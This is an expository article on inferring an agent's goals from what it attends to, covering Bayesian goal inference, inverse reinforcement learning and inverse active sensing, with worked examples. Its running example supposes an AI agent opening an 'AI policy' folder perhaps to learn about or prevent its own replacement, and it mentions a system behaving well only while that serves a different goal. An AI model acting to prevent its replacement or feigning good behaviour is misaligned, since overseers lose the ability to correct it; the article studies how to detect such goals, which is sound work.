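# Inferring an agent's goals from what it chooses to attend to

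## What does it mean to read a goal from what an agent attends to?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot, or a language model that opens files and runs programs. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all worked on the problem, mostly by studying actions such as purchases or movements. Attention is a narrower source of evidence. An agent that looks at one thing usually leaves something else unseen, so its choice of what to look at, read, test or work on gives some information about its goal.

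Suppose a company gives an AI agent one instruction, to summarise last quarter's sales. The agent can see the names of four folders ("sales", "AI policy", "personnel" and "miscellaneous") but not their contents. It opens "AI policy". An observer would see the same click under each of three explanations. The agent may be doing the task carefully, by first checking for rules the folder could hold on how an AI system should handle sales figures. It may want to learn about its own replacement, since a plan to switch to another system could well be there. Or it may be browsing through all four folders and have happened to start with this one.

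In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) put ten language models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, into folders of invented public-service records such as budgets and staffing tables. Nothing in the folders changed unless the agent changed it, so after the first turn every file an agent read was one it had chosen to open. When the instruction was to write a short summary of the files, agents read the records in only half of the runs. When the instruction was open, such as "Do what you want", they read them in 97%. An observer who assumed that an agent asked to summarise files would open them would have been wrong about half the time. Kozachek and Srivastava make no claim about what the agents intended.

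### Three things that go by the name of attention

Opening a folder, glancing at something and ordering a medical test are all information choices, meaning visible choices of what to observe. With software agents, the observer usually has a log of these choices. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) splits such logs into turns, each with an observation, a "thought" (text the model writes to itself before acting) and an action, and it labels retrieving information separately from deciding. The folder agent's log shows which folders it opened, in what order, and which ones it left shut. But opening a folder does not show what the agent did with the contents. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted solutions in the environments where agents were working, and the agents regularly found them but carried on as if they had not.

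Suppose instead that the company had offered the agent two jobs, summarising sales or drafting an AI policy, and let it take one. This would be a task choice, in which the observer sees the option taken, the option refused and, in a good design, the start of the work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty language models pairs of tasks. Each model named its pick on the first line of its answer and then had to do that task. (For long office tasks the researchers cut the answer off after 300 tokens, or word-pieces, but the model had no way of knowing this when it chose.) Because the model has to do the work, its pick is a revealed preference, inferred from a choice, whereas an answer to "which would you prefer?" with no work attached is only a stated one. The pick is still imperfect evidence, because several models strongly favoured whichever option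 was in a particular position. The researchers had to shuffle the order and estimate that bias before drawing conclusions about the tasks.

Internal attention is how strongly each part of the input influences a neural network's output. It can't be seen by watching the agent, so it has to be estimated from inside the network. If the folder agent has read both "sales" and "AI policy" and is now writing its summary, a researcher with access to the network can estimate which words in which file are influencing the next sentence. The result is a salience map, a picture or table that scores each part of the input. One common method uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly.

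Language models also contain numbers called attention weights, which set how much the processing at one position in a text draws on each of the other positions. Despite their name, these weights are only a clue to what the model attends to internally. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) warns that scores built from the weights do not directly measure the input's causal influence on the output, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews work in which quite different attention weights produced the same or nearly the same prediction.

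What an observer can learn also depends on their access to the model. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) could read the internal scores behind each choice when a model's weights were open to download. For the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they had to ask the same question many times and count the answers, as one would with human subjects. An outsider watching one of those closed models open "AI policy" can see only its behaviour.

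### Policy, reward and belief

An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action, or the probability of each action, given everything it has seen and done so far. One click on a folder is a single action sampled from the policy. A reward function represents the goal by assigning numerical scores to states or actions. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from a policy, as Skalse and Abate (2023) define it in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*.

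A belief is the agent's estimate of something it cannot see, written as a probability for each possibility. The folder agent's beliefs are about what each folder contains. An observer who ignores an agent's beliefs can infer the wrong goal. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the customer's address. The drone is trying to reach the customer but sets the pizza down in traffic, and an observer who forgot about the map would conclude that it wants to put pizzas on highways. Similarly, an agent that wrongly expects the sales figures to be in "AI policy" would open that folder while doing what the company asked. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a set of beliefs, and that nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

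For agents that carry out long projects, Levine recommends what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict it. A reward function can therefore predict an agent's choices well without existing as a separate part of the agent. Some readers will object that only the operator of software has goals, and Levine agrees in the case of calculators and compilers.

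Limited ability also makes an agent's goals harder to infer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing at something may have the goal but lack the skill. The folder agent, for example, may just be bad at guessing where sales figures are stored. The paper adds that a system with a different goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal.

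### Wanting to know, and needing to know

An agent can attend to something because it helps with something else. It opens "sales" to get the numbers, and if the numbers were already in the instruction it would have no reason to look. It can also attend to something for its own sake, and then the looking continues when there is nothing to gain from it. *To know or not to know?*, a review of curiosity in animals, calls the first kind of value extrinsic and the second intrinsic. (The extrinsic kind has a standard measure, the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a later decision.)

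An agent may attend to information because it serves another goal or because the agent values the information itself. One way to tell which is to make the information useless and see whether the agent still attends to it. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) reports such a test with people. Each round was a lottery with an even chance of 20 cents or nothing. While waiting for the result, participants could watch one of two sets of cards turn over. One set revealed the result early and the other was meaningless, and neither could change the outcome. Watching the informative set cost between 0 and 5 cents, taken from any winnings. Someone who valued information only as a means would never pay. The 40 people in the first experiment chose the informative cards on 44% of trials and gave up nearly 3% of the money available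 to them.

A model in which people dislike drawn-out uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 people better than a model in which they only maximise money. So these people arguably wanted the information as a means to relief. Whether attention counts as "for its own sake" depends on which goals the observer considers.

Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model moving through a small grid. The model collected a key in every run when a locked door blocked the way. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Its interest in the key was therefore mostly an interest in getting through the door. In the 17% of runs, the model might have been showing a preference for keys or a habit learned from text in which keys usually matter. This experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

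Two of the explanations for the folder agent are similarly hard to tell apart. An agent that reads about its own replacement may want to know about it or may want to prevent it, and the difference would matter a great deal to the company. Browsing widely is also ambiguous. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, reserve "curiosity" for agents that pick an action because they expect its result to improve their predictions. They argue that the variety in what current language-model agents do comes mostly from randomness in their outputs. If they are right, a log showing that an agent opened many different folders is poor evidence that it was trying to learn anything. They leave open whether a model might do some of this learning within its working text, where it would be hard to detect.

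### From choices to a probability for each goal

The usual way to turn choices into a verdict is Bayes' rule. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used it to model how people guess each other's goals:

P(goal | choices) ∝ P(choices | goal) × P(goal)

The observer lists candidate goals and gives each a prior probability, P(goal), based on how plausible it was before the agent did anything. The observer then works out each goal's likelihood, P(choices | goal), which is the probability of the agent's choices if it had that goal. Multiplying each goal's prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the choices. When the agent makes more choices, the observer repeats the calculation, using the old posterior as the new prior. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies this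 rule to animated characters, starting from equal priors and updating after every move.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people who watched a dot travel through a maze with three marked destinations. As long as the path was the shortest route to both A and B, people rated the two about equally likely. Once the dot had passed a wall and stepped towards one of them, people settled on that one. In another condition, the wall had a gap, and the same path around the wall counted against B from early on, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Since an option the dot did not take can be evidence, an observer of the folder agent needs to know what else the agent could have opened. If "sales" was locked, the click on "AI policy" is much weaker evidence of the agent's goal.

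To compute a likelihood the observer needs some assumption about how goals produce choices. The simplest is that the agent always takes the best option. It is too strict, since a single slip would then rule out the true goal for good. Most work uses softmax choice instead, also called Boltzmann-rational choice:

P(a) ∝ exp(value of a / temperature)

Here *a* is one of the options, and its value is how well it serves the goal under consideration. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the options turns the scores into probabilities. The agent is more likely to choose better options, and only the differences in value matter. If one option's value exceeds another's by an amount equal to the temperature, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. If the difference is three times the temperature, the agent is about 20 times as likely to choose it.

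The temperature describes how loosely the agent's choices follow its goal. When the temperature is close to zero, the agent nearly always takes the best option. When it is very high, the agent picks almost evenly among the options whatever its goal is, so its choices reveal almost nothing about it. Baker and colleagues write the same model with a parameter β that multiplies the value, so a high β corresponds to a low temperature. They note that a high β fits efficient paths very well but erratic ones very badly, while a low β fits most paths passably and none closely.

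Softmax is also the last step in a language model, which scores every possible next token and draws one at a temperature the operator can set. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is equivalent to adding a random amount, scaled by the temperature, to each score and taking the token with the highest total. This sampling temperature is easy to confuse with the temperature in goal inference, which describes how closely an agent's choices follow its goal and which the observer has to assume or estimate. An agent with a sampling temperature of zero can open the same unhelpful folder every time, so its choices can be perfectly regular and still follow the goal badly.

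A folder's value for a goal depends on what the agent believes it will find there. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) therefore makes the probability of an action depend on both goal and belief, and infers the two together. This is more realistic than assuming the agent knows everything, but it leaves many more possible explanations to distinguish using the same few choices.

### Few choices, and goals that predict the same ones

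For any two goals, Bayes' rule reduces to a statement about odds:

odds after = odds before × P(choices | goal 1) / P(choices | goal 2)

Everything the observer learns from watching is in the final ratio, and it can disappoint in two ways.

One difficulty is that the observer may have seen too few choices. A single action is often nearly as likely under one goal as under another, so the likelihood ratio stays near one. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model had to choose the most likely goal from a list in a world of stackable blocks. After one observed move, it sometimes gave every candidate the same score, explaining that the move did not distinguish among them. More data usually helps, but errors can remain. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best system named the right goal 14% of the time after seeing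 a tenth of an agent's path and 56% of the time after seeing all of it.

The other problem is that two goals may predict the same choices with the same probabilities. The likelihood ratio is then exactly one, however long the observer watches. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) includes maps designed so that the actions fit both targets equally well and a standard likelihood gives both the same weight. Any preference an observer has between the targets must then come from the prior. The model that best matched people's guesses across all the maps had a prior in favour of easier goals. Suppose that an agent doing its task carefully and an agent worried about its replacement would both open "AI policy", then "sales", and then write a decent summary. Watching that sequence a thousand times would not change the odds between them.

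## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a goal from actions?

Bayes' rule can only compare goals that the observer has already thought of. An observer can list three explanations for one click, but a taxi driver's goal could be any of endlessly many trade-offs between time, fuel and stress. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches the space of possible reward functions for those that would make the observed behaviour a good way of earning reward, so the observer doesn't have to list the goals in advance.

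### The problem behind the behaviour

The search needs a formal description of the agent's situation, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, such as the squares of a maze, and a set of actions. A transition probability P(s′ | s, a) gives the chance of ending up in state s′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. This chance depends only on *s* and *a*, not on how the agent reached *s*. A reward function R(s) scores each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth less the later it comes.

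The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent takes action *a* first and returns to its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum is over all possible next states. A policy is optimal if, in every state, no action has a higher Q than the one the policy takes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for an optimal policy, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the agent's behavior. The observer must also know the transition probabilities, because they can learn little from a choice without knowing where the alternatives would have led. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) cites a 1998 definition by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that also gives the observer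 measurements of what the agent senses. The methods below mostly omit these measurements and assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, which is a poor description of an agent that opens folders to find out what is in them.

### Rewards that fit perfectly and explain nothing

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Suppose the agent takes action a₁ in every state. (This covers every policy, because the observer can relabel the actions in each state so that the chosen one comes first.) Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under a₁ and Pₐ for the same table under some other action. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the definition of an optimal policy, and the argument is short:

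1. The values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. Taking a₁ everywhere is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. In symbols, P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. The reward for the current state drops out, because the agent collects it whichever action it takes.
3. Putting the first line into the second gives (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action *a*.

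These are linear inequalities, so a computer can check them quickly, but too many reward functions satisfy them. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever the agent did, because no other action would have earned more reward. A reward that is the same in every state passes for a similar reason, and so do many less trivial rewards.

Ng and Russell therefore added a preference among the solutions. They look for the reward function that makes this quantity as large as possible:

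Σ [Q(s, a₁) − the best Q(s, a) among the other actions] − λ Σ |R(s)|

Both sums run over all states. The bracket is the margin by which the agent would have done worse with its next-best action. The method caps the size of the rewards, because otherwise multiplying them all by ten would enlarge the margin. The second term penalises rewards, and a larger λ leaves fewer states with any reward. The problem is linear, so standard linear programming software can solve it.

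The margin rules out the all-zero reward, but there is no particular reason to expect it to select the true one. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell presented it as a heuristic and acknowledged that others might work too. This calculation would make an agent that only slightly preferred one folder to another appear to have a strong preference.

When there are too many states to list, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's average speed, and look for the weights. Another version of their method works when the observer has seen only some of the agent's paths. It estimates the reward those paths earn and chooses weights that make this reward higher than what some rival policies earn. It then finds the best policy under those weights, adds it to the rivals and repeats.

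### Allowing for mistakes

All of this assumes an agent that never makes mistakes. When real drivers miss turnings, there may be no reward function under which their behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by giving every possible path a probability.

The observer describes a path ζ by its feature counts, f(ζ). For a taxi route, these might be the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. The path's reward is the weighted sum of these counts, θ·f(ζ), where θ contains one weight for each feature. The weights represent the driver's preferences, and the observer wants to infer them.

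The model must match the agent's feature counts, so if drivers average six miles of motorway per trip, it must predict six miles. This is useful because the reward depends only on the counts. A learner whose counts match the agent's earns as much as the agent does, whatever the true weights are. (For someone who wants to know the goal, this is a slightly worrying fact, since it means the learner can do equally well without having found it.)

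Many probability distributions over paths would give the same average counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow, so that it contains no preferences beyond those in the data. It has a familiar form:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all paths. This is softmax choice applied to whole paths instead of single actions.

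The observer fits the weights by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the counts expected under the current weights. Suppose a driver has two routes that differ only in that one uses the motorway, and takes the motorway on eight trips out of ten. With a weight of zero, the model predicts the motorway half the time, so the gradient per trip is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the weight should rise. It stops rising when the model also predicts 0.8, at θ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the driver had taken the motorway on all ten trips, the weight would grow without limit unless the observer penalised large weights.

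A road network has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the end of the trip to find the total weight of all paths onward from each state. These totals give the probability of each action. The algorithm then works forwards from the start to find how often each state would be visited under the model, and uses those frequencies to compute the expected counts.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which covered over 100,000 miles. They cut the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, and used 22 features. Given the start and end of a new trip, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the one the driver took. Always choosing the fastest route, without using any data about drivers, gave 72%. The model's route matched the driver's over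 at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route. The learned preferences improved the predictions, but much of the accuracy came from knowing the destination. Nobody knew the drivers' true weights, so the test can't show whether the model found them.

The path formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. A later method, maximum causal entropy IRL, lets each action depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL.

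### Keeping more than one answer

Both approaches return a single reward function, and Ramachandran and Amir think that the data in a typical problem are too thin for that. Their opening example has four states, and a high reward in any one of three of them would explain what the agent does. Their answer is to apply Bayes' rule to reward functions. For each candidate R they work out the optimal Q-values, Q\*, and assume softmax choice:

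P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q\*(s, a))

The number α is one divided by the temperature. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior up to a constant. The prior can carry information about the rewards. For instance, if most states probably don't matter to the agent, the observer can use a prior that concentrates near zero.

There is no formula for this posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm starts with a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior probability, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. After many steps, the reward functions it has visited are approximately a sample from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case, which returns only the reward function with the highest posterior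 probability under one particular prior when the agent's policy is optimal and fully known.

They prefer the average of the sample to its peak because the posterior often has several peaks. They prove that the policy optimal for the average reward has the smallest expected loss, so the average is a good rule for choosing an action. It is less good for inferring a goal, because averaging blurs the alternatives an observer cares about. If half the probability is on an agent that wants to do its task carefully and half on one that wants to avoid replacement, the average describes neither.

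Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents, which let them compare the rewards it inferred with the true ones. They generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, gave each a known reward function, and simulated two imperfect agents in it. One had not quite finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method's posterior average was substantially closer to the true rewards than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm.

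Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent is not exploring and that its policy does not change with what it has seen. These assumptions matter for studies of attention because an agent that reads one folder to decide which to open next violates both.

Ziebart and colleagues object instead to applying softmax to each action separately. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. An agent that picks evenly at each fork takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. On the way back, the forks come in a different order, so the probabilities change. A softmax over whole routes gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

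### Two destinations on a small grid

If the observer already has a list of candidate goals, the problem becomes goal recognition, and the observer doesn't need to search through reward functions. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) treats each candidate as an MDP with a known reward. Planning for that reward gives the probability of the observed actions given that goal, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

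In one example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid and moves one square at a time. Its goal is either A, the top-right corner, or B, the bottom-right corner. Each move has a reward of −1, the softmax temperature is 1, and the observer initially gives each goal a 50% probability.

The agent moves right. If the goal is A, the trip takes four moves whether the agent starts by going right or up, so each first move has a probability of one half. If the goal is B, the trip takes two moves starting right and four starting up. This difference of two makes the probability of going right 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. The posterior for B rises to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50), or 64%.

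Next the agent moves up, into the centre. It could also have gone right or back to the left. If the goal is A, the agent needs three moves if it starts by going up or right and five if it starts by going left, so up has a probability of 1/(2 + e⁻²), or 0.47. If the goal is B, it needs one move if it goes right and three otherwise, so up has a probability of only 0.11.

| Observed move | Probability if going to A | Probability if going to B | Posterior for A | Posterior for B |
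|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.50 | 0.88 | 36% | 64% |
| Then up | 0.47 | 0.11 | 71% | 29% |

If the agent had gone right a second time, it would have reached B, but the posterior for B would have been only 75% because one of the shortest routes to A also runs through that corner. The observer would have had to see whether the agent stopped there.

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, get a posterior without computing a policy. For each goal they ask a planning program for two plans, the cheapest one that includes the observed actions and the cheapest one that does not. If the agent could have reached the goal much more cheaply without those actions, it probably had another goal. With softmax choice between the two plans, the likelihood is:

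P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (cost with − cost without)))

On the grid, the observations are "right, then up". The shortest trip to A takes four moves whether or not it includes them, so the likelihood is 0.50. The shortest trip to B takes four moves with them and two without, so with β = 1 the likelihood is 0.12. The posterior for A is 81%, compared with 71% from the step-by-step calculation. The results differ because the first move was a good one for an agent going to B. The step-by-step calculation gives B credit for that move, while the cost-difference method scores the two moves together. So even with two goals, known costs and equal priors, the posterior depends on what the observer assumes about how agents make mistakes.

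The cost-difference method works even if the observer missed some of the actions, since a plan only has to contain the ones that were visible. It also works with any ordinary planner, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's earlier version, *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), needed a modified one.

An observer can also learn an agent's preferences first and then recognise its destination. Ziebart and colleagues did this with their taxi model. In one example, a car was heading west, which made three eastern destinations very unlikely. The relative probabilities of the two remaining western destinations depended mainly on the prior.

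### Agents with habits

Softmax choice treats departures from the best plan as random, but people's choices also follow habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone with two equally short routes to the grocery store who nearly always takes the one through the park. If this person sets off the other way, they are probably going to work. An observer who considers only distances would rate the two destinations equally likely.

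Elhadad and colleagues collect examples of an agent pursuing each candidate goal and train one policy per goal to imitate them. They try three training methods. The simplest, behavioural cloning, learns to predict the agent's next action. Another, a form of IRL, infers a reward function while learning the policy. To recognise the goal behind a new path, they compare the observed actions with those each policy would have produced and pick the goal whose policy has the smallest average difference.

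The test of habits used a simulated agent on a 9×9 grid that always went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of verdicts that are right with the share of true cases the method finds; a perfect score is 1. All three versions of the method scored 1 after the first 20–40% of a path. A baseline that had learned each goal's best actions by trial and error, without the examples, scored between 0.3 and 0.5, or about chance. The gain is large, but the test is rather easy because the agent's two habits differ from the first move.

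In a harder test, the agent made pointless turns before each move. With six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, behavioural cloning scored 0.84 and the baseline 0.57. When the agent took perfect shortest paths, the baseline tended to do better if there were only a few goals. With four goals and 10% of the path visible, it scored 0.72, and no version of GRAIL exceeded 0.64. However, the baseline's scores had a standard deviation of 0.28 over ten tasks, so that difference is only weak evidence that the baseline is better.

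The method needs labelled examples for every goal, and it always picks a goal from the list, even when the true one is missing. To use it on the folder agent, the company would need logs labelled as showing that agent investigating its own replacement, which seem hard to obtain.

Habits can also distort the tests researchers use to compare methods. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, point out that the usual test sets come from one family of planning programs and don't include different routes to the same goal. They generated five plans per goal, hid some of the actions, and tested a leading method that relies on landmarks, facts that must become true on any route to a goal. In one block-stacking puzzle with half the actions hidden, the method identified the goal from only one of the five plans.

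With half the actions visible, the method's precision over the whole test set (the share of its chosen goals that were correct) was 90% if it had to succeed on at least one of the five plans and 54% if it had to succeed on all of them. The figures were 57% and 13% with a tenth of the actions visible, and 95% and 93% with every action visible.

Some of that drop is not due to planner bias, because getting five answers right is harder than getting one right. The comparison with the old test set is also less clear than Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest. With a tenth of the actions visible, the method's accuracy was 85% on the old set, while on the new set it ranged from 76% under the strictest rule to 95% under the loosest. Still, when few actions are visible, the method's answer often depends on which of several good plans the agent happened to follow.

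### Rewards that a person can read

Modern IRL usually stores the inferred reward in a neural network, where people can't read it. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write the reward as a short Python program. The model receives states from an expert's behaviour and from a random agent's, and it writes programs intended to score the expert's states higher. An evolutionary search keeps the best programs, and the model improves them using the states they got wrong.

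Sapora and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert examples per task, the programs separated expert states from the others perfectly, including on examples the search had not used. The researchers then trained new agents on the inferred rewards. An agent that had to learn many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward and 31% for one trained with an older imitation method that had 2,000 examples per task.

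The result was different for one task involving opening a matching door, which the researchers had invented so that the language model could not have seen it before. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 35% for agents trained on the inferred reward. The inferred program may reward the wrong thing in situations the examples didn't cover. Or it may reward the right thing but give agents too little guidance toward it, a problem Sapora and colleagues found in another task. Success rates alone can't show which explanation is right, but a person can check by reading the program.

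What the language model has learned about typical tasks acts as a prior over rewards, which Sapora and colleagues say is why few examples are needed. This prior could also make an unusual goal harder to infer. Programs also suit some situations better than others. On a simulated humanoid body, whose state is a long list of numbers, agents trained on the inferred programs scored about 5,800 to 5,900 points, while those trained on a neural-network reward scored about 6,500.

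## What does a choice of what to observe reveal about a goal?

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, and such an agent would never need to look at anything. To infer a goal from a glance, a medical test or an opened file, the observer needs a model in which the agent is unsure of something and can act to reduce that uncertainty.

### The value of information

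In such a model, the value of information is the difference between two expected payoffs:

value of looking = expected payoff from looking and then deciding − expected payoff from deciding now

The agent then subtracts the time, effort or other resources the look uses. *Attention When You Need* (Matthew, Boominathan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1966 paper by Howard as an early account of this trade-off. A look is evidence about a goal because its benefit depends on the agent's goal, so agents with different goals can value the same look differently.

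Suppose an agent has to guess two yes/no facts, X and Y, each equally likely to be true or false. Each fact has a gauge, and the agent may read one gauge before guessing both facts. X's gauge is right 90% of the time and Y's is right 60% of the time. The agent's goal consists of two weights, the points it gets for guessing each fact correctly.

Without a gauge, the agent guesses each fact correctly half the time. Reading X's gauge raises its chance of guessing X correctly from 0.5 to 0.9, so the reading is worth 0.4 times the weight on X. Reading Y's gauge is worth only 0.1 times the weight on Y. If the agent cares three times as much about Y, with weights of 1 on X and 3 on Y, then X's gauge is worth 0.4 and Y's is worth 0.3, so the agent reads X's. An observer who assumed that agents look at what they care about most would wrongly conclude that this agent cares more about X.

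If the agent always takes the better option, reading X's gauge shows that it cares at most four times as much about Y as about X. Suppose instead that the agent chooses by softmax with a temperature of 0.1, and that the observer considers two goals equally likely, one with weights of 3 on X and 1 on Y and the other with the weights swapped. An agent that cares more about X reads X's gauge almost every time, but an agent that cares more about Y also does so 73% of the time. Seeing the agent read X's gauge should therefore raise the observer's probability that it cares more about X from 50% to 58%.

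Reading Y's gauge would have been much stronger evidence, because an agent that passes over a good gauge for a poor one probably has a strong reason. An agent that cares more about Y reads Y's gauge 27% of the time, and one that cares more about X reads it about twice in 100,000 tries, so the posterior probability that the agent cares more about Y would exceed 99.9%.

All this assumes that the agent starts out with no idea about either fact. An agent already certain of Y ignores Y's gauge however much it cares about Y. In fact it doesn't need to be certain. If its best guess is right with probability *p* and the gauge is right with probability *q*, the value of reading the gauge is:

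weight × (q − p), or zero if p is larger than q

An agent that is 60% sure of Y has no use for a gauge that is right 60% of the time, because even a contrary reading would give it no reason to change its guess. The folder agent might leave "personnel" shut because it doesn't care about personnel, thinks it knows what the folder contains, or expects the contents to be unreliable.

Matthew and colleagues found the same effect in an agent that watches for a faint signal and chooses at each moment how closely to attend. Attending more closely makes the next observation more accurate but carries a larger penalty. Under the optimal policy, the agent doesn't attend while the signal is very unlikely, attends when it is unsure, and stops attending and acts once it is nearly certain that the signal is there.

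When large amounts of attention require little enough effort, the agent checks at regular intervals. It checks more often when detecting the signal earns a larger reward, or when signals are more common or shorter. Frequent checking could therefore mean that the agent cares a lot or that it expects something to happen soon. *Computational elements of natural vision* similarly describes a task in which people's changing beliefs about events, rather than features of the image, determined where they looked next.

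### Inverse active sensing

Active sensing means choosing observations to help make a decision, as a doctor does when ordering tests to reach a diagnosis. In *Inverse Active Sensing*, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020) infer what a doctor cares about from the tests the doctor orders.

In their model, the doctor orders tests one at a time and eventually announces a diagnosis. A complication can come first and end the episode. Its probability depends on the disease and on the test, since invasive tests may be riskier. The doctor tries to minimise the expected value of this loss:

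loss = A(θ) if the diagnosis is wrong + B(θ) if a complication comes first + the sum of C(test) × price for every test ordered

Here θ is the patient's true disease. The accuracy weight A can be larger for a lethal disease than for a mild one. B is the weight on missing the deadline, and C is the weight on the cost of each test. The observer wants to infer these weights.

The doctor doesn't know θ and has to act on a belief about it. After each test that passes without a complication, the doctor updates that belief:

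P(θ) after ∝ P(θ) before × P(result | θ, test) × P(no complication | θ, test)

The last factor means the doctor learns something just from the patient staying well. Suppose two diseases are equally likely and, when the chosen test is used, one causes a complication 20% of the time and the other 2%. If the test result fits both diseases equally well and no complication occurs, the probability of the more dangerous disease falls from 50% to 45%.

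The doctor must then decide whether to test again. The expected loss from stopping comes from the chance that the best available diagnosis is wrong. The expected loss from another test combines its price, the risk of a complication and the loss the doctor expects after seeing the result. The doctor stops when no further test has a lower expected loss than stopping. A doctor who is certain of the diagnosis always stops, since another test could only add expense and risk.

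The final diagnosis also depends on the weights. If missing disease 1 has a weight of 0.25 and missing disease 2 has a weight of 0.75, a doctor who has stopped testing should announce disease 2 whenever its probability is above 25%. Two doctors with the same evidence can therefore announce different diseases because they weight the two mistakes differently.

If the doctor continues testing, the best test depends on how much it is expected to reduce the later loss, how likely the patient is to get through it without a complication, and what it costs. A doctor who puts a large weight on complications may choose a less informative test because it is safer. An observer who considered only how informative each test is would misunderstand that choice.

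To allow for mistakes, Jarrett and van der Schaar use softmax choice over all the tests and possible diagnoses, with a lower expected loss making an option more likely. The observer also considers several kinds of strategy. The doctor might plan optimally, look only one step ahead, or simply seek the most information. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over strategies and weights together:

P(strategy, weights, temperature | data) ∝ prior × the product of the softmax probabilities of all the doctor's choices

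The observer can leave the probabilities of the test results out of this product because the results don't depend on what the doctor wants, but still needs them to work out what the doctor believed at each step. Jarrett and van der Schaar sample from the posterior much as Ramachandran and Amir did, by moving between neighbouring points on a grid of possible weights. Each move requires solving the doctor's decision problem again for the new weights.

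### Simulated doctors and hospitals

Jarrett and van der Schaar first tried the inverse method on a simulated doctor who treated patients awaiting surgery. The doctor had one test for illnesses that could complicate the operation. In judging accuracy, the doctor gave a weight of 0.75 to missing such an illness and 0.25 to a false alarm. Jarrett and van der Schaar simulated 300 episodes and gave the observer a uniform prior over the weights, and the observer's posterior peaked at the true values.

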